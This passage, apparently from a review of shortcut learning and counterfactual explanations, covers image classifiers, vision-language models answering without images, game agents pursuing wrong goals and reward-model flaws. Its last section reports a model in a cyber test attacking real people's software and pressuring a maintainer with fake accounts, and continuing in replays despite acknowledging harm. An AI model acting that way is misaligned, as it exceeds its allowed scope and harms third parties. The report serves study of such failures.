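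DeGrave and colleagues edited images by hand to separate the features. Swapping the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray raised the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 about a millionfold for the negative image and lowered them by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of a negative image raised the odds about 700-fold. Random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. These edits identified the proxies the network used, whereas covering the lungs could only have shown that the network didn't need the lungs.

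The case also shows that testing on data from new hospitals can miss some shortcuts. The patient's position, for example, differed between positive and negative images in both of the researchers' datasets, so a model could use it and still do well on the outside data.

Later work has looked for such proxies before anyone trains a model. In 2023, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that each detect one kind of shortcut. If such a network can tell positive from negative X-rays, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but none in three datasets assembled by medical professionals. Like a partial-input baseline, the method is limited because it finds shortcuts in the data and not in a model. In 2025, *A Pipeline for Automated Quality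 Control of Chest Radiographs* still listed patient positioning and text on the image among the shortcuts that developers need to screen for.

### When an unchanged answer is a pass and when it is a failure

DeGrave and colleagues modelled their edits on CheckList, a method for testing language software. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList to make such tests routine. Testers list the abilities a model should have, such as handling negation or names, and write up to three types of test for each. The table gives one example of each type, with failure rates for systems of the time.

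| Type of test | What the tester does | The model passes if | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance | Changes the place name in a tweet about an airline | Its rating of the tweet's sentiment stays the same | 20.8% (Google's sentiment service) |
| Directional expectation | Changes the person's name in one of two questions that mean the same | It no longer calls the questions duplicates | 35.1% (BERT, a language model) |
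| Minimum functionality | Writes simple sentences such as "The food is not poor" | It gives the right answer | 54.2% (Google's sentiment service) |

The term "invariance test" can mislead, because alarming invariance explanations come from failed directional tests. A model passes an invariance test when its answer stays the same. If it fails, the tester has found a counterfactual about a spurious feature ("if only the tweet had mentioned Canada instead of Cuba, its rating would have been different"), which identifies the proxy. A failed directional test can instead produce an invariance explanation, such as "even though the questions are now about different people, the model still calls them duplicates". This shows that the model ignored the people's names, but not what it used instead.

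Some directional tests can't reveal that a model ignores a feature. In one, the tester adds a sentence such as "You are lame" to a tweet, and the model fails only if its rating becomes noticeably more positive, so a model that ignores the insult passes. To detect an ignored feature, the tester has to require a change, not just forbid one in the wrong direction.

In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs. The study tested CheckList as a whole, so it doesn't show which type of test was responsible. Much stronger language models have replaced the ones in the table, but the distinction between the types of test doesn't depend on the model.

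### Answering questions about missing images

Recent models that accept both images and text can often answer a question about an image they haven't received. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of late 2025 the questions from six benchmarks without the images, and didn't tell them anything was missing. The models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average, and often described the absent image in detail.

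That percentage makes images look less important than they are, because it includes lucky guesses. One benchmark has 2,000 medical questions with five options each, so guessing would get 20% right. The last column subtracts 20 points from both scores before comparing them.

| Model | Without images | With images | Share of accuracy kept | Share kept beyond guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
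| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |

Gemini-3-Pro was the most accurate of the three models when given images. Adding images raised its score by more than its score without them, which is inconsistent with the paper's statement that no model gained that much on any benchmark.

In a test like the one for sentence pairs, Asadi and colleagues also trained a small language model on the text of chest X-ray questions, without the images. It outperformed every leading model they compared it with and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. The questions evidently contain strong cues, but this doesn't prove that the leading models use those cues when they can see the X-ray. The researchers say they don't claim that models never use images.

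In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) labelled a model's answer to a question about an image as suspect if the model gave the same answer in nearly the same words without the image. They then used a simple linear method to predict this label from the model's internal activations while the image was present. On matched pairs, where guessing would be right half of the time, the method was right 72% of the time for one model and 61% for another. They hypothesise that the label covers two different faults, answering from the wording of the question and answering from a false internal picture that the model has formed. The label is also uncertain, because a model that used the image may still reach the answer that the text suggested.

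*MMGist* (2026) attributes models' success without the image to two likely proxies, wording that gives away the answer and general knowledge. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) explains why training doesn't prevent this. A model that ignores the image can do almost as well on the training objective as one that uses it, and the model starts training with a language component that already works well. The same problem arises with the agent's coin at the end of the level, where two rules earn nearly the same reward.

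How much a model depends on the image varies greatly with the task. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), models answered 40% to 69% of the basic questions with the image and only 5% to 9% without it. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that removing the images lowered scores by up to 60 percentage points on some tasks and hardly at all on others. Some developers now run this check routinely. For example, *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026) presents a Polish benchmark and tests models on it once without the images and once without the questions.

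### Are stripped inputs a fair test?

A picture with 95% of its pixels masked and a question reduced to the word "did" are both unlike anything in training. The model must still choose an answer, and its choice may be weak evidence of how it treats ordinary inputs. Feng and colleagues largely accept this. They call the shortened questions "rubbish examples" and attribute their results to the models' overconfidence on inputs that have no right answer. When they trained the models to be uncertain about such inputs, accuracy on ordinary ones barely changed. This suggests that the models' behaviour on shortened questions was partly separate from their behaviour on ordinary ones, although the models may just have learned to recognise very short questions.

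To answer this objection, Carter and colleagues made the fragments familiar by training new networks on only the top-ranked 5% of pixels. These networks classified fragments of new pictures with 92% to 95% accuracy, and Carter and colleagues conclude that the fragments contain real patterns from the data. However, an earlier network had chosen the pixels that best supported its own answer, so the new networks may have learned to infer that answer from which pixels were kept. Networks trained on randomly chosen pixels don't have this problem, and they reached 50% to 54% accuracy. Scattered pixels therefore do carry information, but the 92% to 95% accuracy may overstate how much.

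The objection is strongest where a program searched for the input. The program selects sufficient subsets, reduced questions and metamers because they keep the model's answer, and a long enough search may find one that does so by chance. The networks in the first table did no better than random guessing on random fragments. Removing the image from every question involves no search, though the model may still behave oddly without one. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) found that LLaVA, a model that accepts images, did worse on purely textual questions than the language model it was built on. But that kind of odd behaviour should lower accuracy, so it can't explain why models get so many answers right. Images also go missing in practice, for example when an upload fails, and a language model, unlike most classifiers, can reply that it sees no image.

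The result depends on how the tester removes the image. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) reports that Gemini-1.5-Pro answered 41.4% of the questions in a video benchmark correctly without the video, although the benchmark's makers had reported a figure below 15%. The paper suggests that small differences in the prompt made the model answer where it had previously refused.

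Testers can avoid most of these problems by replacing the intended feature instead of removing it. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) added a leg to pictures of animals and asked five models to count the legs. On average the models were right 2% of the time, because they generally gave the usual number for the animal. This unchanged answer shows that the models disregarded the extra leg and used what they remember about animals as a proxy. Difficulty seeing the leg may have contributed, since a thin leg is easy to miss, and newer models may do better. Replacement would also improve the football question. If a tester replaced "Broncos" with "Panthers", the question would still be an ordinary one, but the right answer would become San Jose State, so a model that still answered "Stanford University" would be wrong.

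## Game-playing agents that pursue the wrong goal

In a game, testers can change the intended feature without making the input strange. They can move the coin to another platform, leave the rest of the level unchanged, and watch a whole run to see whether the agent is still skilled and where it goes.

### Four games with two possible goals

Langosco and colleagues trained neural-network agents on arcade games with program-generated levels. Each agent practised on about 100,000 levels, so it had to learn to play rather than memorise a route. In every game, a second goal fitted the training reward about as well as the intended one. The researchers then changed the levels so that the two goals required different behaviour.

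| Game | Training levels | Test levels | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin is always at the right-hand end | The coin is in a random place | Usually ran past the coin to the end |
| Maze with cheese | The cheese is always in the top right corner | The cheese is in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | The goal is a yellow diagonal line in a random place | A yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem 89% of the time (102 runs) |
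| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

In the last game, only opening a chest earns a reward, and each chest uses up one key. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless, but the agent went out of its way to get them. Occasionally it spent the rest of a run trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

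Whether the third agent learned the wrong goal depends on what its designer wanted. A follow-up, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), points out that the goal in this maze is ambiguous, so choosing the gem is a fault only if the designer meant the goal to be a line. It used a smaller maze without dead ends, where even an agent that moves at random usually reaches one of the two objects before time runs out. Reaching the gem is therefore weak evidence of a goal unless the tester also checks how skilfully the agent got there.

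In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent pursue it much more reliably. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, scattering the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. The agent in the cheese maze needed more varied training. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, and the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

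They also worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it. Even the agent that had only found coins at the end of the level missed the coin less often than that. So the coin probably had a small influence on the agent, which strongly tended to run to the end wherever the coin was but didn't always do so.

### Two descriptions of the same agent

The invariance explanation "even if the coin is moved, the agent runs to the end" rules out the intended goal of reaching the coin. The counterfactual "if the end were moved, the agent would turn" identifies a proxy goal, but it depends on a guess that the end of the level attracts the agent.

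The guess seems to be wrong. Langosco and colleagues replaced the wall at the end of a level with one that the agent could walk through, though they did not move the end itself. An agent whose goal was to reach the wall should have stopped there or come back. The trained agent kept going right all 114 times it got there. Its goal is therefore better described as "move right" than as "reach the end", and an agent with that goal would probably not turn if the end were somewhere else.

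Another unchanged action ruled out the suspected proxy: the agent kept moving right even after passing the wall. Invariance explanations can thus test a guess about the proxy as well as the intended goal. For an agent like this one, there may be no good counterfactual about its direction. An obstacle might make it jump or step back, but if it simply moves right, nothing a tester could put in the level would change its overall direction.

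The test with the wall also revealed a mismatch between two parts of the system. During training, a second part of the network, the *critic*, learns to predict how much reward is coming, and the part that chooses actions learns from those predictions. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's predictions for 950 images with and without a visible coin. The coin had no discernible effect on the predictions, but the end of the level raised them a great deal. When the agent could walk through the wall, the critic's prediction was highest just before the agent reached it, but the agent kept walking. Someone who explained only the critic would have concluded that the system's goal was to reach the wall.

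### Levels on which two goals come apart

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a precise account of which levels are informative. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal:

argmax V_proxy(π) ⊆ argmax V_true(π)

Here V is the average reward that a policy π earns on the level under each goal. A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy is not also best for the true goal. Moving the cheese out of the corner usually makes a level distinguishing, unless the cheese lands on the only path to the corner, where a mouse heading for the corner would get it anyway.

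The definition helps explain why training often fails to correct a wrong goal. Suppose the total reward on any level lies between 0 and 1, and 1% of the training levels are distinguishing. An agent that always follows the proxy does as well as possible on the other 99%, so its average reward is at most 0.01 below the best possible. If training stops when the average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible, the agent may keep the wrong goal.

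Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid worlds. In the first, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the dish is the proxy. The third is a version of keys and chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training, then tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, the agents needed about 1% distinguishing levels to learn the right goal in the dish game and about 10% in the other two, so the 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not a general threshold.

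Below those shares, the agents earned little true reward on the distinguishing levels but a lot of proxy reward, so they did not fail for lack of skill.

They also mapped what one agent did on 122 levels that differed only in where the cheese was. The agents found the cheese in some squares and not in others, and more varied training enlarged the area where they succeeded. So a tester who moves the cheese only once may pick a square where the agent behaves well and wrongly conclude that it learned the right goal, or may find a failure that occurs in only one part of the maze.

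A program can search for levels where the agent fails. Abdel Sadek and colleagues let an adversary choose training levels with high *regret*, which is the best possible reward on a level minus the reward the agent earned. This usually increased the share of distinguishing levels. In the game with the corner, every version of the method taught the right goal when only 1% of the underlying levels were distinguishing. In keys and chests, however, one version did worse than training on random levels. It had to estimate the best possible reward from the agent's own past runs, and the estimates were poor because the agent rarely achieved a high score.

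The adversary needs to know the true reward but not the proxy, like a tester who removes the intended feature. A similar search could find invariance explanations, such as a level where the cheese is two steps away and the mouse still heads for the corner. It would also find levels that the agent fails through lack of skill, so someone would have to watch the runs to separate these from levels where the agent pursues the wrong goal.

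### Reading an agent's rule from a decision tree

If the agent's policy is simple enough to read, the tester may not need to move anything. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) presents SYMPOL, a method that trains a decision tree to play a game. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. Earlier researchers often trained a neural network and then fitted a tree to imitate it. The small trees made this way often played much worse than the network, so reading the tree was a poor guide to what the network did. SYMPOL trains the tree directly, so the tree that the tester reads is the policy that plays the game. After pruning, SYMPOL's trees had about 50 nodes on average.

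The case study uses DistShift, a small grid world in which the agent has to avoid lava and reach a goal square. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The agent trained with SYMPOL solved the task, but its decision tree showed that it had learned a much simpler rule. It avoided stepping into lava and kept an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall to the goal on that map. When Marton and colleagues placed the goal and lava randomly, the agent got stuck. They retrained it on varied maps, and with the new tree it identified the goal and walked into it.

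If no question in a readable decision tree concerns the goal square, then moving that square cannot directly change any of the agent's choices. The reader can therefore prove the "no matter where" claim for every input instead of relying on a set of examples. Such a proof is infeasible for large neural networks. The tree also contains the counterfactuals, since each question marks a point where a different answer could lead to a different action.

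However, the case study is not a clear example of a wrong goal. Marton and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization, but Langosco and colleagues' definition of that term requires the agent to still act capably in the new environment. They tested their definition on simulated runs in a 20-by-20 grid. Runs to the goal's old location looked as purposeful as runs to the real goal, with a probability of 0.9999 that a goal-directed agent had produced them. For runs that wandered at random until they happened on a memorised path, the probability was 0.07. An agent that gets stuck against a wall seems closer to these random runs.

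The case study was also an easy test for the readers, who had built the method and knew that DistShift was designed to test generalization. Nobody measured whether an outsider would have spotted the problem. Readable trees also do not suit every game. In a simulated moon landing, SYMPOL averaged −57 points, while a neural network averaged 241.

### Semifactuals for game-playing agents

Gajcin, Jeromela and Dusparic developed the first programs that generate semifactuals for agents of this kind. In *Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, they describe two methods that differ in the direction of the search. SGRL-Advance starts from the present situation and tries out future actions: "even if the agent did this next, it would still make the same choice afterwards." SGRL-Rewind goes back a few steps and tries out a different past. In the experiments, both searched up to three actions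 away, and a genetic algorithm chose among the possible sequences according to five properties:

- *Validity*: the outcome is the same in the new situation as in the original one. This is a requirement, while the other four are matters of degree.
- *Temporal distance*: only a few actions separate the two situations.
- *Stochastic uncertainty*: this concerns how likely the outcome is to stay the same when chance events differ, such as a tree growing back.
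- *Fidelity*: the agent itself might plausibly have taken the actions that lead to the new situation. The score is 1 − p(a₁)·p(a₂)·…, where p(a) is the probability that the agent would take action a, and lower scores are better.
- *Exceptionality*: something unexpected happens along the way.

The published formulas don't fully match these aims. According to the text, the search should favour unlikely events and paths on which the outcome could easily have changed, but the formulas favour likely events and paths on which the outcome was unlikely to change. This may be only a notation error.

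Gajcin and colleagues tested the methods in two 5-by-5 grid worlds. In one, the agent has to shoot a dragon, which it can do only from the same row or column with nothing in between. Trees and walls get in the way, and the agent can chop them down or walk around them. In the other, the agent crosses a frozen lake where it may slip. The methods found a semifactual for 87% of the situations in the first world and all of them in the second, compared with 83% and 80% for S-GEN, the method for borrowers described earlier. The new methods also did better on most of the properties, but they were designed to optimise those properties and S-GEN was not.

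Ninety people then took part in a user study with the dragon game. Each saw nine situations, with a semifactual from one of three methods explaining why the agent had not chopped or had not fired. Afterwards, they predicted the agent's next action in new situations without explanations.

| Explanations from | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| SGRL-Advance | 77.6% |
| SGRL-Rewind | 75.0% |
| S-GEN | 68.6% |

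The differences were not statistically significant. More importantly, every group saw explanations and none saw counterfactuals, so the study can't show whether semifactuals helped. Random guessing among six actions would be right about 17% of the time, but the participants knew the rules and could often have worked out what a sensible dragon hunter would do. That strategy would fail with an agent that had learned the wrong goal, but the study did not include one.

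Another obstacle to using these methods on an agent like the one in CoinRun is that both searches reach new situations only by playing the game from an existing one. Nothing the agent does in CoinRun moves the coin, so no sequence of actions, forward or backward, leads to a level where the coin is somewhere else. An inspector would have to edit the level to move the coin and then run the agent, and wouldn't need the search.

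### The same step can serve different goals

Gajcin and colleagues define the outcome that a semifactual explains as any function of the situation, including the agent's choice of goal. In their experiments, though, the outcome was always the agent's next action. An unchanged action provides little evidence about whether the agent has the goal its developers intended.

In a hypothetical 5 by 5 grid, an agent is in the middle of the left-hand column and a door is in the middle of the right-hand column. In training, a coin was always at the door. The agent may have learned to pursue the coin or the door, and in either case it moves sideways before it moves up or down.

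| Change to the grid | Next step if it wants the coin | Next step if it wants the door |
|---|---|---|
| None | Right | Right |
| Coin moved to the top right corner | Right | Right |
| Coin moved to the top left corner | Up | Right |
| Wall placed directly to the agent's right | Up or down | Up or down |

The second row gives a valid semifactual: "even if the coin were in the top right corner, the agent would step right." An agent that wants the coin would also step right, so the semifactual can mislead readers into thinking that the agent ignores the coin. In the last row, the action changes although neither agent's goal does, so a counterfactual about a single step can mislead as well.

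A step to the right is weak evidence that the agent is pursuing the door. The coin can move to 23 other squares, and in 19 of them it is still to the agent's right, so even an agent pursuing the coin steps right. Suppose a tester thinks the two goals are equally likely, moves the coin to one of the 23 squares at random without noting which, and sees the agent step right. An agent pursuing the door was certain to do this, and one pursuing the coin had a 19/23 chance, or 83%. The probability that the agent is pursuing the door therefore rises only from 50% to 55%.

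Watching the whole run is far more informative. In 20 of the 23 positions, the coin is off the straight path to the door, so the agent collects it only if its goal is the coin. A single run from any of these positions is therefore enough to tell which of the two goals the agent has. In the other three positions, the coin lies on the way to the door, so the run can't distinguish the two goals.

A semifactual generator for wrong goals should therefore compare whole runs. The simplest outcome to compare is where the agent ends up. A more general one is the goal that best explains the run, which can in principle be inferred using Langosco and colleagues' definition. The probability of a candidate reward R after a run τ is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by p(τ | R), the probability that an agent pursuing R would behave that way. Langosco and colleagues concede that this calculation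 quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that useful priors over goals are hard to define. The calculation may still be manageable for an inspector who suspects only two or three goals.

### Counterfactual pictures with an unchanged clue

Researchers have tested counterfactuals for game-playing agents more thoroughly, including in an experiment where people had to find a fault. In Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, 60 people who were not experts in machine learning compared two agents that played Space Invaders, a game in which a ship at the bottom of the screen shoots at descending aliens. One agent was normal, but the researchers had hidden the ship from the other, so its input didn't show its own position. Both agents scored about the same on average.

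Participants played the game for five minutes, watched each agent play, and said which agent had a malfunction and what that agent couldn't see. They then looked at ten explanations for each agent. Each explanation had a scene from the game, an altered scene in which the agent would supposedly have acted differently, and a picture highlighting the changes. For half of the participants, a neural network generated the altered scene. For the others, a program searched 25 million recorded scenes for the most similar one with a different action. Afterwards everyone answered the questions again.

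| Altered scenes | Found the flawed agent before | Found it after |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 57% | 90% |
| Retrieved | 63% | 47% |

After seeing the generated scenes, 60% also named the hidden ship as the flaw, which nobody in that group had done after watching the videos. The final difference between the groups, 27 people out of 30 against 14, is too large to attribute to chance. However, the researchers used a different setting for the flawed agent's pictures to make the changes easier to see.

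In the generated scenes for the flawed agent, aliens and other objects changed but the ship never moved. People concluded that the agent ignored the ship because the ship never had to change. The retrieved scenes sometimes did move the ship, which hid this clue. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) gives the same explanation, that counterfactuals are sufficient for this task if they leave one object alone while the others frequently change. The best evidence that counterfactuals expose a flawed agent is therefore partly evidence about invariance.

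That inference is risky, because an object may stay unchanged in a picture for other reasons, for example because the image generator cannot move it. An invariance explanation would test the claim directly by moving the ship and showing that the agent does the same thing, but nobody has compared the two methods.

Many of the pictures may not have been counterfactuals. Huber and colleagues generated scenes with the same method, gave them to the same two agents, and found that the agents took the action the scene was meant to produce only 17% to 18% of the time, compared with 53% to 70% for scenes generated with their own method. Both ranges may be too low, because the agents normally see four successive frames and in this test saw one frame four times. Even so, most of Olson's participants probably found the flaw with the help of captions that were often false.

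Huber and colleagues then set participants a harder task that comes closer to identifying a goal. They trained three agents to play Pacman with different rewards. One earned the usual points, most of which come from eating blue ghosts. Another earned points only for eating power pills, and the third earned them for every step it stayed alive. Participants saw five scenes for each agent and chose up to two objects as most important to its strategy. They scored a point if they chose the right object and no wrong one.

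People who saw only the scenes averaged 0.80 out of three points. Those who also saw counterfactuals averaged 1.18 with Olson's method and 1.65 with the new method, which did reliably better than either alternative. But the researchers had excluded anyone who never opened a counterfactual, rushed, or wrote nonsense. These exclusions reduced the new method's group from 30 people to 23 and removed nobody from the group without counterfactuals. The people who remained in the new method's group may have been more attentive, which would exaggerate the benefit.

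Although counterfactuals helped participants understand the agents' strategies, they did not reliably help them choose which of two agents should play for them, either to score more points or to survive longer. The cautious agent survived about nine times as long as the one that hunted blue ghosts but scored less than half as much, though many people assume that an agent that lives longer will collect more points. An inspector could similarly recognise what an agent pursues but wrongly believe that pursuing it serves the intended goal.

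## Reward models and language-model agents tested by changing one fact

An inspector can test which goal a game-playing agent has learned by moving an object in the game, and can test a language model by editing the text it reads. Researchers have edited the answers that reward models score. They have also edited the notes an agent was working from, then let it continue.

### What training pushes a language model towards

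Training pushes a language model towards whatever the reward model scores highly, so the reward model is a direct place to look for a wrong goal. If the reward model gives long answers high scores regardless of content, the language model has an incentive to write long answers. An inspector can discover that incentive before the language model learns from it.

Finding the incentive isn't enough to determine what the language model will learn, since an agent can learn a wrong goal even from a correct reward, as the CoinRun agent did. In Shah and colleagues' terms, a flawed reward model is a faulty specification for the language model trained on it. The reward model's own flaw is an ordinary shortcut, learned from examples of what people preferred.

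A single score means little. Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers to the same question, and turn the difference between the two scores, r_A and r_B, into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If a reward model scores answer A one point higher than answer B, the probability that A is preferred is 73%, and with a three-point lead it is 95%. The decision that needs explaining is therefore the choice between two answers. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, were the first to produce counterfactuals and semifactuals for such choices.

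### Rewriting an answer along one attribute

Their method starts with a question, the answer that the reward model prefers and the answer that it rejects. It uses a list of 15 attributes, including helpfulness, harmlessness, relevance, verbosity and sensitivity (whether an answer involves private information). For each attribute, it goes through these steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, picks out the words in each answer that bear on the attribute.
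2. GPT-4o rewrites the preferred answer to make it worse in that respect, and the rejected answer to make it better, keeping its changes close to those words.
3. The reward model scores both rewritten answers.
4. The program compares each rewritten answer with the other original. If the preference flips, the rewrite is a counterfactual. If it doesn't, the rewrite is a semifactual.

In one example, a student asks for advice about school exams. When GPT-4o rewrote the preferred answer to be vaguer, the answer's score fell but stayed above that of the rejected answer, so the rewrite was a semifactual. When GPT-4o rewrote the preferred answer to encourage cheating, its score fell below that of the rejected answer.

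Jiang and colleagues summarised each model's behaviour by calculating how often changing each attribute flipped its preference. They compared three small reward models on three datasets, using comparisons on which all three models agreed. Two of the models, v1 and v2, share an architecture and differ only in their training data. Only v2 had trained on the dataset about harmful requests, and on that dataset its preferences flipped most often when the preferred answer became more harmful, more revealing, less neutral or more willing to answer. The other two models ranked the attributes similarly to each other (a correlation of 0.68), but v2's ranking correlated only weakly with theirs (0.16 and 0.10). The researchers had reason to expect this difference, so detecting it is modest evidence that the method works.

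The attributes that could spoil a preferred answer were mostly different from those that could rescue a rejected one. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.03 to 0.49 across models and datasets. Spoiling an answer resembles testing whether an attribute is necessary, and rescuing one resembles testing whether it is sufficient, so running only one of these tests would give a partial picture of what the model rewards.

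### A flip also depends on the original gap

Jiang and colleagues call an attribute strongly relevant if changing it flips the preference and weakly relevant if it doesn't. They cite experiments by McCloy and Byrne in support, but those measured people's beliefs about causes, which need not match how a model behaves.

One problem is that a flip depends on how far apart the two original scores were. Suppose one reward model scores the answers 2 and 1, and another scores them 4 and 1. A rewrite that lowers the preferred answer's score by 1.5 points flips the first model's preference but not the second's, although both scores fell by the same amount. A model that flips often may be very sensitive to the attributes, or its original scores may have been close together.

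This matters for the paper's comparison of v1 and v2 on a request for information about the owner of a phone number. Both models preferred the answer that protected the owner's privacy. The five rewrites that lowered v1's score most all flipped its preference. For v2, only two of the top five did, those for sensitivity and informativeness. Jiang and colleagues conclude that v1 doesn't recognise the privacy concern and that v2's preference has a more trustworthy basis. But the sensitivity rewrite flipped v1's preference too. The example shows that v1's preference was easier to overturn, which could reflect a smaller gap between its scores for the two answers.

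The semifactuals for v2 are also less reassuring than they look. v2 kept its preference when GPT-4o made the answer less relevant, less helpful or more harmful. Keeping it when the answer became more harmful may have been right or wrong, depending on how harmful the new answer was compared with the rejected one, and the label "semifactual" doesn't record that.

The rewrites also change more than one thing. GPT-4o was told to make each answer worse (or better) overall as well as on the named attribute, and the short answers in the dataset about harmful requests changed a great deal. An inspector needs smaller edits to show that one attribute is responsible.

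### When the preference stays the same but the score goes the wrong way

Jiang and colleagues found such an edit while examining a question about betting on dog fights. The preferred answer avoided the question. GPT-4o made this answer less appropriate by inserting "the hell", and v2 scored it higher than the original. The edit counts as a semifactual under the method's definition because v2 would still prefer the refusal to the answer that discussed betting, even if the refusal were rude. A reader would find nothing wrong with that preference, since a rude refusal may well be better than helping, and would see the fault only by comparing the rude refusal with the polite one.

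The researchers then collected 110 pairs of answers that differed in this phrase and counted how often each reward model preferred the rude version. Two of the models, LlamaOB and LlamaSW, were larger, with 8 billion parameters each, and were among the best available at the time.

| Reward model | Preferred the rude version |
|---|---|
| Pythia | 75% |
| v2 | 56% |
| v1 | 51% |
| LlamaOB | 30% |
| LlamaSW | 15% |

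A model that ignored rudeness would prefer each version about half the time, give or take nine percentage points with 110 pairs. So v1 and v2 may have ignored the phrase, while Pythia tended to reward it. The two larger models usually penalised it, though not reliably. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their semifactuals group scores that fell a little with scores that rose. This is a serious loss for an inspector, because a preference can stay the same while the score moves in the wrong direction. An invariance explanation for a reward model should report the scores along with the decision.

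### Removing the question

These reward models date from 2024 or earlier, but later ones have had related faults. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports that scores changed little when researchers deleted the question and left only the answer, but changed a lot when they altered the numbers in the answer or disrupted its chain of reasoning. Deleting the question is the reward-model equivalent of asking about a missing image, and the results suggest that the models mostly judge whether an answer is internally consistent.

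This doesn't prove that reward models ignore the question. A worked solution to a mathematics problem often restates the problem, so the score may rest on information that appears in both the question and the solution. Pairing a sound solution with a different question would be a stricter test. If the score stayed high, a language model could in principle earn reward for solving a different problem from the one it was given.

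*reWordBench* (2025) makes the opposite kind of change, altering the wording or format of the inputs in ways that should not affect the ranking of the answers. Leading reward models became substantially less accurate, and on some changes they did worse than chance. Reward models can therefore be too invariant to the question and too sensitive to the wording, the same two faults that Jacobsen and colleagues distinguished in image classifiers.

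### Replaying an attack with the facts corrected

An inspector can also ask whether a false belief explains an agent's actions. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing how well AI models can hack. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, made by the company Anthropic, had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately connected the test to the internet, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

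In the worst run, the model tried to slip harmful code into a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) records that no real-world harm resulted. The model had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Perhaps it would have stopped if it had known they were real.

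In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI by replaying the run. During a long task, an agent periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the harmful code, added corrections to it, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access produced the results of the model's actions, so the replays could not hurt anyone. In separate copies of the run, the researchers asked the model directly whether attacking would harm a real person and whether the attack was within the scope of the exercise.

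The researchers changed more than one fact. They wrote 16 compatible corrections, which stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They then ran 25 replays with each even number of corrections, from 0 to 16. Even the version without corrections was less misleading than the original, because they had first replaced words such as "persona" and "sim" with neutral ones.

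With about four corrections, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But its behaviour did not change, and with all 16 corrections it still continued the attack in all 25 replays. "Continued" includes preparing, attempting or completing a further attack.

The researchers sensibly added the corrections together. If they had added only one fact, other details in the summary might have been enough to keep the attack going, which is the problem of overdetermination. But if the model had stopped after the combined corrections, nobody would have known which one was responsible.

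The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 corrections, and the model continued in only three of 25 replays. The invariance explanation is that the model attacked even when its notes described the target as a real and unrelated person, which counts against the idea that it merely lacked information. The counterfactual is that it would usually have stopped if the notes had forbidden the attack, which shows that it could still change course.

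### Did the model fail to believe the facts or disregard them?

The most alarming interpretation is that Mythos 5 knew it would harm someone and went ahead. Its answers to the direct questions support this, because they show that it had taken in the corrections. However, asking about harm prompts a model to consider it, and a model working on a difficult task may never do so unprompted. Among the models that attacked, the share of attacking runs containing any explicit reasoning about real-world harm ranged from 11% to 57%.

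The results also depended on how the question was worded. Six of the seven models in Järviniemi and colleagues' main analysis frequently attacked in situations where they answered that attacking would harm real people. When the question was whether the maintainer was real, only three showed a clear gap between answers and behaviour, the Anthropic models Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Mythos 5 may also have changed its answer between the start of a replay, when it acknowledged a real person, and the time it acted. In the replays with 16 corrections, the researchers asked the model about the maintainer after every turn. As the task progressed, it answered more often that the maintainer was simulated, although nothing it had seen supported this.

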